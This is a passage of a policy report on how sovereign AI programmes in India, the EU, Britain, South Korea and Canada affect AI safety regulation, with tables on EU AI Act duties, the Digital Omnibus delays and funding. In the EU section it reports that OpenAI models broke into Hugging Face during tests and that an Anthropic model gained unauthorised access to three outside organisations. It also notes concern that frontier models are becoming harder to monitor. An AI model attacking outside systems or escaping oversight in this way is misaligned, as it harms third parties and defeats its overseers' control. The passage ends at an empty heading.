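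Then, in July 2026, S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government would start drafting AI regulation. In an interview reported in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he justified this by saying that the United States had been the loudest opponent of regulation, "but today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". In October Shrivastava cited Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company's systems as reasons for proper guardrails.

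Civilizational framing doesn't explain these changes, because it was part of Indian politics throughout, while policy went from no law to prior permission and back. Industry pressure and the wish to spread AI quickly in a poor country better explain the light rules. Modi told the summit that India "does not see fear in AI", but within months his officials began asking for guardrails, after they became worried about foreign models. As in Washington, events seem to have influenced policy more than framing did.

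So far the change is mostly a promise. On October 8 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said a consultation paper on regulation would appear within 30 days and that industry would have to do most of the work (Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026)). He singled out deepfakes as a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)). By December 6 the paper was still not out, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). The excuse is at least plausible, given that month's news about AI and encryption.

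Vaishnaw also announced that only companies on an approved list will be able to bid for government AI projects, so that departments use AI safely and within set limits. This measure could matter sooner than a law. The government could require tests for dangerous capabilities before adding a company to the list. It could also use the list to favour models that express opinions it likes, which would bring India closer to Russia's values test without any new law.

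## Has the pursuit of technological sovereignty loosened the European Union's AI rules?

The European Union already has the kind of binding AI law that India is still discussing. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly issued. EU leaders have since talked increasingly about technological sovereignty, and in July 2026 they postponed a large part of the Act. The delay does not by itself show that the pursuit of sovereignty loosened the rules, because the postponed duties concern uses of AI such as hiring software and medical devices. The duties on frontier developers remain, and the European Commission is reportedly preparing its first cases under them.

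### Ruling other people's technology, or building one's own

In EU texts, sovereignty sometimes means the power to set rules that foreign companies must follow if they want European customers, and sometimes means having European chips, data centres and models. These meanings can conflict on safety. A government that cares about its power to regulate has a reason to enforce its law against American companies, while one that wants European companies to build AI may come to see the same law as a burden on them.

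The AI Act reflects the regulatory meaning of sovereignty. The European Commission writes in its online guide, *AI Act*, that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The EU could lead through regulation without having a competitive AI model of its own.

The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 put more weight on building European AI capacity. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes it as a set of steps for making the EU a global leader in AI. The Commission planned up to five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each, along with work on data, skills and the use of AI in industry. It also promised to make the AI Act easier to comply with, so the plan already combined building capacity with simplifying rules.

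On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology that runs hospitals and power grids, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). The package contains a new chips law and a Cloud and AI Development Act, and Parliament and the member states still have to agree on both. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists the main sums: €120 billion more for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. Most of these are targets for money the EU hopes to attract, and none is for testing models.

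The cloud proposal responds to European companies' weak position in the European cloud market. They held about 29 per cent of it in 2017, and their share has fallen since, according to the Commission's figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* found the words "sovereign" and "sovereignty" 72 times in the proposal's 129 pages, without a definition. Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* explains that the proposal would create an EU-wide method for assessing the sovereignty of cloud and AI services and steer public buyers towards those that comply. The assessment criteria would therefore define the term in practice. If they included access for independent evaluators, a sovereignty policy could also improve safety.

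### What developers of frontier models have to do

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only the uses of AI. Parliament and the member states added the chapter on models during the negotiations, which ended a year after ChatGPT came out.

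The developer of any general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or after it learns that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it considers that model just as capable.

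Systemic risk brings four further duties. The Act states them briefly, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail.

| Duty in the Act | What the code adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Attention to four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Limits on acceptable risk, set in advance, and a report to the Commission's AI Office for each model |
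| Report serious incidents without undue delay | A first report within 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Protect the model and its hardware | Security strong enough for a stated class of attacker |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

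On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion.

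These are the strongest frontier duties of any government covered so far, but they still depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The campaign groups behind the letter already favour tougher regulation, but they describe the weakness fairly.

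### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year "stop the clock" on the AI Act, covering both the rules for general-purpose models and those for high-risk uses. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Four months later, the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a pause for the high-risk rules only.

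| Rule | Original Act | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | Once standards are ready, by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | Once standards are ready, by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
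| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage companies to provide it | Companies take measures, with no guaranteed level |
| Registering systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk after all | Required | Abolished | Required, with less information |
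| AI in machinery | Full high-risk rules | No special exemption | Equivalent rules under machinery law, due by August 2, 2028 |
| Tools that make sexual fakes of real people or child abuse images | No specific ban | No ban | Banned |
| Duties on models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025 | Kept | Kept |

Legislators rejected some of the Commission's cuts and added others of their own. The negotiations missed their April target because of a dispute about regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament adopted the compromise on June 16, and the member states gave final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules.

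The high-risk rules include requirements for human oversight, good data, record-keeping and protection against attack. They cover accidents, such as a medical device failing because of its AI, though most wouldn't stop a frontier model from escaping. Delaying them by 12 to 16 months therefore reduces safety as defined here.

The loss also lasts longer than the dates suggest. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply can stay there without meeting them, and its maker can keep selling new units, until the design changes significantly. Every product launched during the extra time can benefit from this, so a company with a mediocre hiring tool now has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

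The same law strengthened the AI Office. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the office now also supervises certain AI systems from companies that make general-purpose models, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines. The regulation gives the office procedures for on-site inspections, binding commitments and periodic penalties. The Commission lost the minor option of formally approving a code of practice through an implementing act, but developers' duties don't depend on that approval.

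*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the Omnibus from the other side. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels only delayed the requirements. That description is mostly right about the text, since a company that complies in 2028 will face much the same requirements as it would have in 2026.

### The reasons officials gave, and one they wouldn't give

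The regulation opens with 47 recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons. Their main reason for the delay is that the standards companies need for compliance and the national authorities meant to supervise those companies were late. They also want to lower costs, help smaller firms and "enhance competitiveness and innovation". The legislators do not give sovereignty as a reason in any of the recitals.

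Late standards justify some delay. If the law requires adequate accuracy but nobody has settled how to measure it, careful companies may spend heavily on the wrong tests and careless ones can claim to have passed. But late standards can't explain everything in the Omnibus. Companies didn't need a technical standard to train their staff, and a later deadline would have been enough to deal with late machinery standards.

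Competitiveness explains those changes better than sovereignty does. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on the European economy set much of the agenda, called in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules. The two arguments overlap, because a Europe that wants its own technology needs companies that can make it. But competitiveness is a reason to ease the rules for any business in Europe, including an American one, whereas sovereignty would favour European businesses.

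The recital doesn't mention American pressure, but this proves little, because legislators would hardly write there that they had given way to Washington. The pressure was public. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and in November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief on steel tariffs to softer EU digital rules. This may well have made Brussels keener to simplify its rules. But if American pressure had determined the content of the changes, they would probably have eased the duties of American frontier developers. Instead, the changes kept those duties and gave the developers' supervisor more power.

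### France and Germany changed which rules they disliked

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. In a joint paper reported by Reuters, they proposed codes of conduct, at first without sanctions, and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI. France had a domestic developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, a young company. When the negotiators agreed on binding duties anyway, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

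Two years later, France and Germany wanted relief from the rules on applications, and called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk duties at a summit on European digital sovereignty they hosted in Berlin on November 18, 2025. This is the closest link between sovereignty framing and looser rules in the European record. Their call can't have caused the Omnibus, which the Commission published the next day and must have drafted earlier, but the two governments did present lighter duties as part of a sovereignty programme.

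The French and German governments also used sovereignty to argue for more control, at least over foreign suppliers. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron called AI a question of "sovereignty and strategic self-determination", and he later said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", as quoted by Chatham House. France has long wanted European cloud rules that keep sensitive public data away from providers subject to foreign law. In Berlin, Chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that Europe must not leave technological leadership to the United States and China.

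These demands are strict about ownership and jurisdiction, but they don't require more thorough testing of models, and hosting a dangerous model in France instead of the United States doesn't make it safe. The two governments mostly pushed to reduce safety duties, and which duties they opposed depended on which of their industries would have to comply. The machinery exemption fits this pattern, since Germany is Europe's largest maker of machines and probably gains most from it.

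### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their extra duties. Zhang Ying (2026), in a legal commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, writes that there were more than 30 recipients.

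Two of them soon got more attention. During tests that summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technological sovereignty, said in October that the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of.

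The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

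The companies' best defence is that the Act doesn't apply to research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and a separate clause exempts testing before release. Zhang explains that the developers' duties depend on somebody placing a model on the market. In its technical report, OpenAI called the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack an "internal-only research model" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

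Andrš argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act, and parts of the law support this. One recital exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps to write a company's commercial software, or to train its next product, might fail that condition. Under the Act, developers should also assess systemic risk over a model's whole life, and their duty to notify the Commission can begin before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

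The companies' reading of the exemption seems better for a model that a company only tested and never used for anything else. Lawmakers pictured a prototype that couldn't hurt anyone until it went on sale, and the exemption was sensible for that case, but it makes much less sense for an agent that can attack outsiders from inside a laboratory. The Commission has a stronger case if a model already on the market also took part, or if the companies' precautions for their commercial models were weak in the same way. If the Commission loses, the EU will have roughly the same gap as China, whose chatbot rules also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. The Omnibus could have closed the gap, but Parliament had adopted the final text weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

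### Whose industry would pay?

Sovereignty supported both sides of the debate. It helped to justify questioning American companies under European law when it meant the power to regulate, and it helped France and Germany argue for delay when it meant the capacity to build technology. One could therefore predict very little about the AI Act from how often EU leaders mention sovereignty.

The division between delayed and surviving duties follows the interests of European industry fairly closely. The delayed high-risk rules affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the surviving frontier duties mostly bind American companies. Mistral, the main European developer with reason to worry about the frontier duties, had asked for a pause in both sets of rules but got only the high-risk delay.

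Differences in practical readiness produced much the same division. The code of practice for models was finished by July 2025, while companies facing the high-risk rules were still waiting for standards. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed. The machinery exemption is the best evidence that industry's wishes mattered in their own right, because late standards alone would not have required it.

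The summer's incidents probably explain why the Commission moved so quickly once it had its powers, but not why the frontier duties survived, because the Commission had already spared those duties in November 2025, before Mythos and any of the break-ins. So far it has used only its mildest power, the request for information. Even a large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would cost European industry little, and it would not show whether the Commission would be as strict with Mistral.

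## What do the sovereign AI programmes of the United Kingdom, South Korea and Canada say about safety?

Britain, South Korea and Canada want some of the same independence that EU leaders talk about, but their smaller markets give them less leverage over American developers. Each is spending public money on a domestic AI industry and has an institute that tests AI models. Only South Korea has a law with safety duties for frontier developers, and when it took effect, the government believed it did not cover any existing model.

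### Britain has early tests and no frontier law

Britain's main strategy is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which is mostly about computing power, skills and wider use of AI. The UK government launched its Sovereign AI Unit in April 2026, arguing that the country must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" to control its future prosperity and security.

The British plan's aims for self-sufficiency are fairly modest. According to Chatham House, the plan divides computing power into what the state owns or allocates, what private companies run in Britain, and what foreign partners provide. A data centre abroad can therefore be part of the plan.

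The UK's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million. According to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), it buys stakes of £1 million to £10 million in start-ups and gives them free access to public supercomputers. This support can help a promising company, but it won't pay for a frontier model.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, explained the reasoning in an interview quoted in *Competing Views of Sovereignty*, a blog post on trade law. The United States had just stopped non-Americans from using Anthropic's strongest models. Narayan said that Britain has no company making frontier language models and doesn't make the essential computer chips. He said it therefore needs "chips on the table", meaning something that Americans or Chinese want enough to keep Britain supplied, so sovereignty on this view is mostly bargaining power.

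Little of the sovereign AI funding is for safety. One exception is a challenge in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, in which the Sovereign AI Unit acts as an early customer. The challenge, set with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for technology that helps organisations test AI agents and manage their risks. This could produce useful tools, but the government would still need people with the authority to act on the test results.

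### What changed when the British institute was renamed

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes such as fraud and making child abuse images.

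Critics could reasonably see this as a gesture to the new administration in Washington, but the institute continued to test frontier models before release. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), a South Korean report, describes one such test of a new OpenAI model. The institute had the model carry out a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts, and the institute published the result.

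The institute also kept working on loss of control. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund, with Canadian and private partners, for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The fund is strong evidence that the institute had not given up on safety in the narrow sense.

The renamed institute has made minor changes to its work, doing less on social harms and more on crime, but there is no good evidence that it tests frontier models less. The American centre dropped "safety" from its name four months later and has fared much worse, so the name is evidently a poor guide to what such a body does.

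The British institute's main weakness is that it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily and has no power to delay a release. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, and ministers spoke of making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding, but no bill followed. In September 2026 a spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) said "we should not assume" that existing law would always be enough. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government still couldn't agree a month later on how far new rules should go or which risks they should address.

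On December 6 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a British AI law. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also told the BBC a law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

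The point about limits is correct, since a British law can't stop someone from training a dangerous model in California or Hangzhou. The point about access is weaker. The EU has much stricter rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed its code of practice, though they would lose far more by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain. When the US government cut off foreign users in June 2026, Britain's lack of an AI law did not protect it. A narrow duty to let the institute test a model before release would mostly put into law what leading companies already do, so they seem unlikely to leave over it.

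Reynolds's argument reverses the usual fear about sovereignty. The British government gives its dependence on foreign models as the reason for not regulating them. If that reason is sincere, more independence might make ministers more willing to legislate.

### South Korea holds a contest for sovereign models

South Korean officials want far more independence than British ones. In June 2025 the South Korean government announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI. Chatham House reports that the government's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company or government. The strategist also spoke of escaping the "neo-imperialism" of the US-China technology race.

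South Korea's programme centres on a contest to build national foundation models. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected* (2025) reports that the ministry of science picked teams led by Naver, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC and LG. The teams were to use only domestic technology, and the original goal was to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

The judging was much stricter about sovereignty than safety. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud in January 2026 for failing the sovereignty requirement. Its model had foreign weights in its encoder, the component that turns an input such as an image into numbers the model can use. Safety was one of five subjects in a set of benchmarks worth 10 points, along with mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability, according to The Korea Times'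 *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). A team with a poor safety score would therefore lose only a few points.

The next round had no separate category for safety. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) gives the weights as 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. However, the judges did credit LG's team for its attention to safe and trustworthy AI.

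The best Korean model in the same round scored 47 on one widely used index, about 75 per cent of the best American model's 63. The target was 95 per cent. The Korean model's makers then went out of the contest, apparently because users found it less convenient than the others.

### The AI Basic Act and whom it binds

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before the contest existed, and the Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Providers of generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and label realistic fakes. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as energy and transport, must plan for risks and allow a human to intervene. Of the Act's three sets of duties, those for developers of "high-performance" AI come closest to the EU's rules for frontier models.

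South Korea classes a system as high-performance if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, adds two criteria, that the system uses state-of-the-art technology and that it could broadly affect fundamental rights. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) lists a risk management plan, protection of users throughout the system's life and reporting among the duties.

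Officials called this a world first. It was a first among countries, but the EU's duties on frontier developers had already applied for five months. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the Korean duties, so in practice they applied to nobody. Some models released since then have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, but developers rarely publish the figure.

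The Act's penalties are small. A company is fined only if it ignores a corrective order, and the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000). Foreign companies with revenue of at least 1 trillion won may have to appoint a representative in South Korea. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003 per cent of revenue, compared with 3 per cent in the EU. For at least the first year, the ministry will also generally hold off on investigations and fines, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

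National models that reach the threshold are subject to the same duties as any others, except that the Act exempts AI used solely for defence or national security. The exemption could matter to SK Telecom's team, which has supplied its model for defence work. But the national models are most likely too small to reach the threshold. By the rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly an eighth of the Korean threshold but above the EU's.

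A new programme may change that. The South Korean government will put 4.7 trillion won into a frontier model meant to compete with the best Chinese open models, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). This includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. At that price, the largest stake Britain's fund offers would buy about 45 chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cautious guess for that generation, all 10,000 would reach 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The first Korean model to come under the frontier duties could therefore be state-funded.

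### Testing after release, and the case for not slowing down

South Korea set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and the Act gives it a legal basis. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, including for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Money Today found that the institute evaluated none of them before release, because the country has no legal or institutional channel for developers to hand over unreleased models.

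The ministry replied that South Korea leads in publishing results. Its institute did publish an evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model by the Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* describes this as the institute's first evaluation of a locally developed multimodal model. But the ministry also said that Britain had carried out only two such projects, both with the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the British report on OpenAI's model that the same article describes. Publishing results after a model's release is also only a partial substitute, because anyone who has already downloaded an open model can keep it even if it turns out to help with cyberattacks.

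Claude Mythos changed the debate in Seoul as it did in Washington and New Delhi. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, told parliament the country needed a frontier programme partly to respond to cyber threats. Legislators also reacted, and 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between late June and early August. One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety, and another would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. Others would loosen the labelling rules.

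In September, when several American executives were calling for a slower pace, Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon rejected the idea for South Korea. As 박 (2026) reports in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, Bae wrote that slowing down is very different for a country that is catching up than for one in the lead. He wanted to speed up research and industry boldly while keeping effective controls on the risks.

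This is the race argument made by a country that is behind. It is more reasonable than the leader's version, because a country whose best model scores 47 against 63 doesn't determine how fast others move. But if leaders won't slow down because others are close behind, and followers won't because they are behind, nobody slows down. Bae's second point also depends on controls that South Korea mostly hasn't built, because its institute sees models only after release and its regulator isn't yet issuing fines.

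### Canada sells safety as a reason to use AI

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems. Critics found it vague, and it was still in committee when the prorogation of Parliament in January 2025 ended all pending bills. Canada's sovereign AI programme began only in December 2024, with the Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, so it can't explain why the bill stalled for so long, but it may help explain why nobody revived it. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, soon said that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits.

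The Government of Canada uses sovereignty framing throughout its national strategy of June 2026. It describes AI as a field dominated by "hegemons and hyperscalers" and plans to build what it can at home, share what it can with allies and buy the rest. The strategy also contains mild civilizational framing, in a chapter on making AI reflect Canadian culture and heritage. This framing does not lead to a values test, and the concrete promises are about French, Indigenous languages and support for artists.

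Canada's AI strategy puts safety first among its six pillars for a commercial reason. The government wants 60 per cent of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12 per cent in the year to mid-2025, and it argues that people won't use what they consider dangerous. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

That argument is reasonable and gives a government focused on growth a motive to spend on safety, but it favours the kinds of safety that customers can see. The strategy promises a Canada Trusted AI Certification for products, watermarks on AI-made content, and new laws on privacy and online harm. A business choosing an accounting tool won't notice whether the underlying model could copy itself or help someone make a pathogen. The strategy addresses those dangers through the AI Safety Institute, which is to carry out "transparent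 evaluations", and a promise to work with frontier companies. It does not propose requiring those companies to cooperate.

Canada, unlike the other two, supports work on safer designs. Its strategy promotes LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that could oversee other AI systems. It also promises support for research on Canadian foundation models "built with safety at their core", but doesn't name a sum. Canada is one of the few countries whose government presents safety as the intended strength of its sovereign models. The strategy is less convincing when it describes Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments, as operating at the frontier. Narayan's view that frontier models come from America and, a few months later, from China is closer to the truth.

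### Did sovereignty take money from safety?

| | United Kingdom | South Korea | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Be a maker of AI and gain leverage | Control the whole stack and catch up | Reduce exposure to foreign powers and build trust |
| Main sovereign money | £500 million for start-ups | 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a frontier model | Over C$2 billion for computing, then C$700 million more |
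| Safety institute | Tests some models before release | 42 models tested, all after release | C$50 million to expand it |
| Duties on frontier developers | None; bill promised in 2024 | In force above 10²⁶ operations, with small fines and a grace period | None; 2022 bill lapsed |
| Main change in 2025 and 2026 | Institute renamed and refocused; ministers turn against a law | Act takes effect; frontier programme announced | New strategy puts safety first but proposes no frontier law |

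Canada's figures allow the closest comparison. The government's 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million to start the safety institute, a ratio of 40 to 1. The 2026 strategy provides another C$700 million of computing for small and medium-sized companies and another C$50 million for the institute, a ratio of 14 to 1. The institute's sum equals what the strategy gives to a programme for creative artists. Safety's share rose on this narrow comparison, though the strategy also promises a supercomputer without giving its price. The institute's C$50 million may not be new money, since the sum is the same as in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) points out that the strategy mixes new measures with ones already announced. However, the strategy's promise to "expand" the institute suggests that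 the money is new.

Britain's AI Security Institute gets about eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, or roughly £60 million. The Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million would fund the institute for about eight years, but nothing suggests that ministers took the unit's money from the institute, which was well funded before the unit existed and still is.

South Korea's new programme allocates 4.7 trillion won of public money, 3.9 trillion for chips and 800 billion for training data, which leaves nothing in the announced plan for evaluating the model. Companies must match the public money and could spend some of theirs on testing. One per cent of the government's share would provide 47 billion won for evaluation, or about $35 million, more than three times what the American centre gets in a year.

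Sovereignty budgets grew much faster than safety budgets, but safety budgets were not visibly cut. Chips cost much more than evaluators, so a ratio of 14 to 1 isn't shocking in itself. It matters more whether the institute can access a model in time and whether anyone has to listen to the institute, and most of that costs very little. South Korea could amend the Act to create a channel for testing models before release, and Britain could make its existing practice compulsory.

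Equity investment gives these governments a much larger conflict of interest than they had when they only funded research. Britain's unit takes shares in start-ups, Canada plans a C$500 million fund that can do the same, and South Korea's 4.7 trillion won is an equity investment. In South Korea, the same ministry runs the programme and enforces the Act. If its institute finds a dangerous capability in the new national model, the officials who would have to order a correction will also have funded the model.

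## Who controls the safety of a sovereign system built on foreign models and chips?

A government that owns part of a national model may oversee it leniently, but it can at least have the model's internals inspected. Many sovereign AI projects give governments less access than that because foreign companies supply the main parts. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the online version of its index, covers some 170 projects. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April 2026, though some of these projects may have undisclosed partners.

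### From imported chips to a national label

A health ministry that wants a chatbot in its national language first needs chips, which will probably be Nvidia's. Joshi cites a CNAS finding that Nvidia supplies the processors for 52 per cent of infrastructure projects in the index. The US government decides whether the chips can be exported and on what terms. Once they are running, the local operator can switch them off, but Nvidia still writes their software updates.

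Once the chips are in a local data centre, inspectors can visit it and a court can order the operator to stop, but the ministry cannot use either power to find out how the model running there will behave.

The choice of model matters most for safety. If the ministry rents access to a foreign model over the internet, the developer keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, and the ministry can only ask the model questions and study the answers. The ministry can instead download an open-weight model, which its own staff can test thoroughly, alter and run without anyone's permission.

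A local team fine-tunes the foreign model on national data and the government gives it a national name, but the name doesn't change who controls each part of the system.

| Part of the system | Who can test it | Who can change it | Who can monitor its use | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported chips | The maker, and the buyer in part | The maker, through updates | The operator, which may have to report to the exporting government | The operator; the exporter can stop further supplies |
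| Local data centre | The operator and local inspectors | The operator | The operator | The operator or the local government |
| Foreign model used online | The developer; the ministry only by questioning it | The developer | The developer | The developer or its home government |
| Open-weight model run locally | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; nobody can recall every copy |
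| Locally adapted version | The local developer and anyone it admits | The local developer | The local operator | The local operator or a regulator |

National models often start from open weights. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports that 40 of the 50 model projects in the CNAS index disclose how they built their models. Of these, 17 started from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and four did both. Meta's Llama was the most common base, with 14 of 36 disclosed uses, followed by France's Mistral with seven and China's Qwen with five. So in over half of those 40 projects, the local team could examine the base model as closely as it liked, if it had the expertise.

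### What local adaptation does to safeguards

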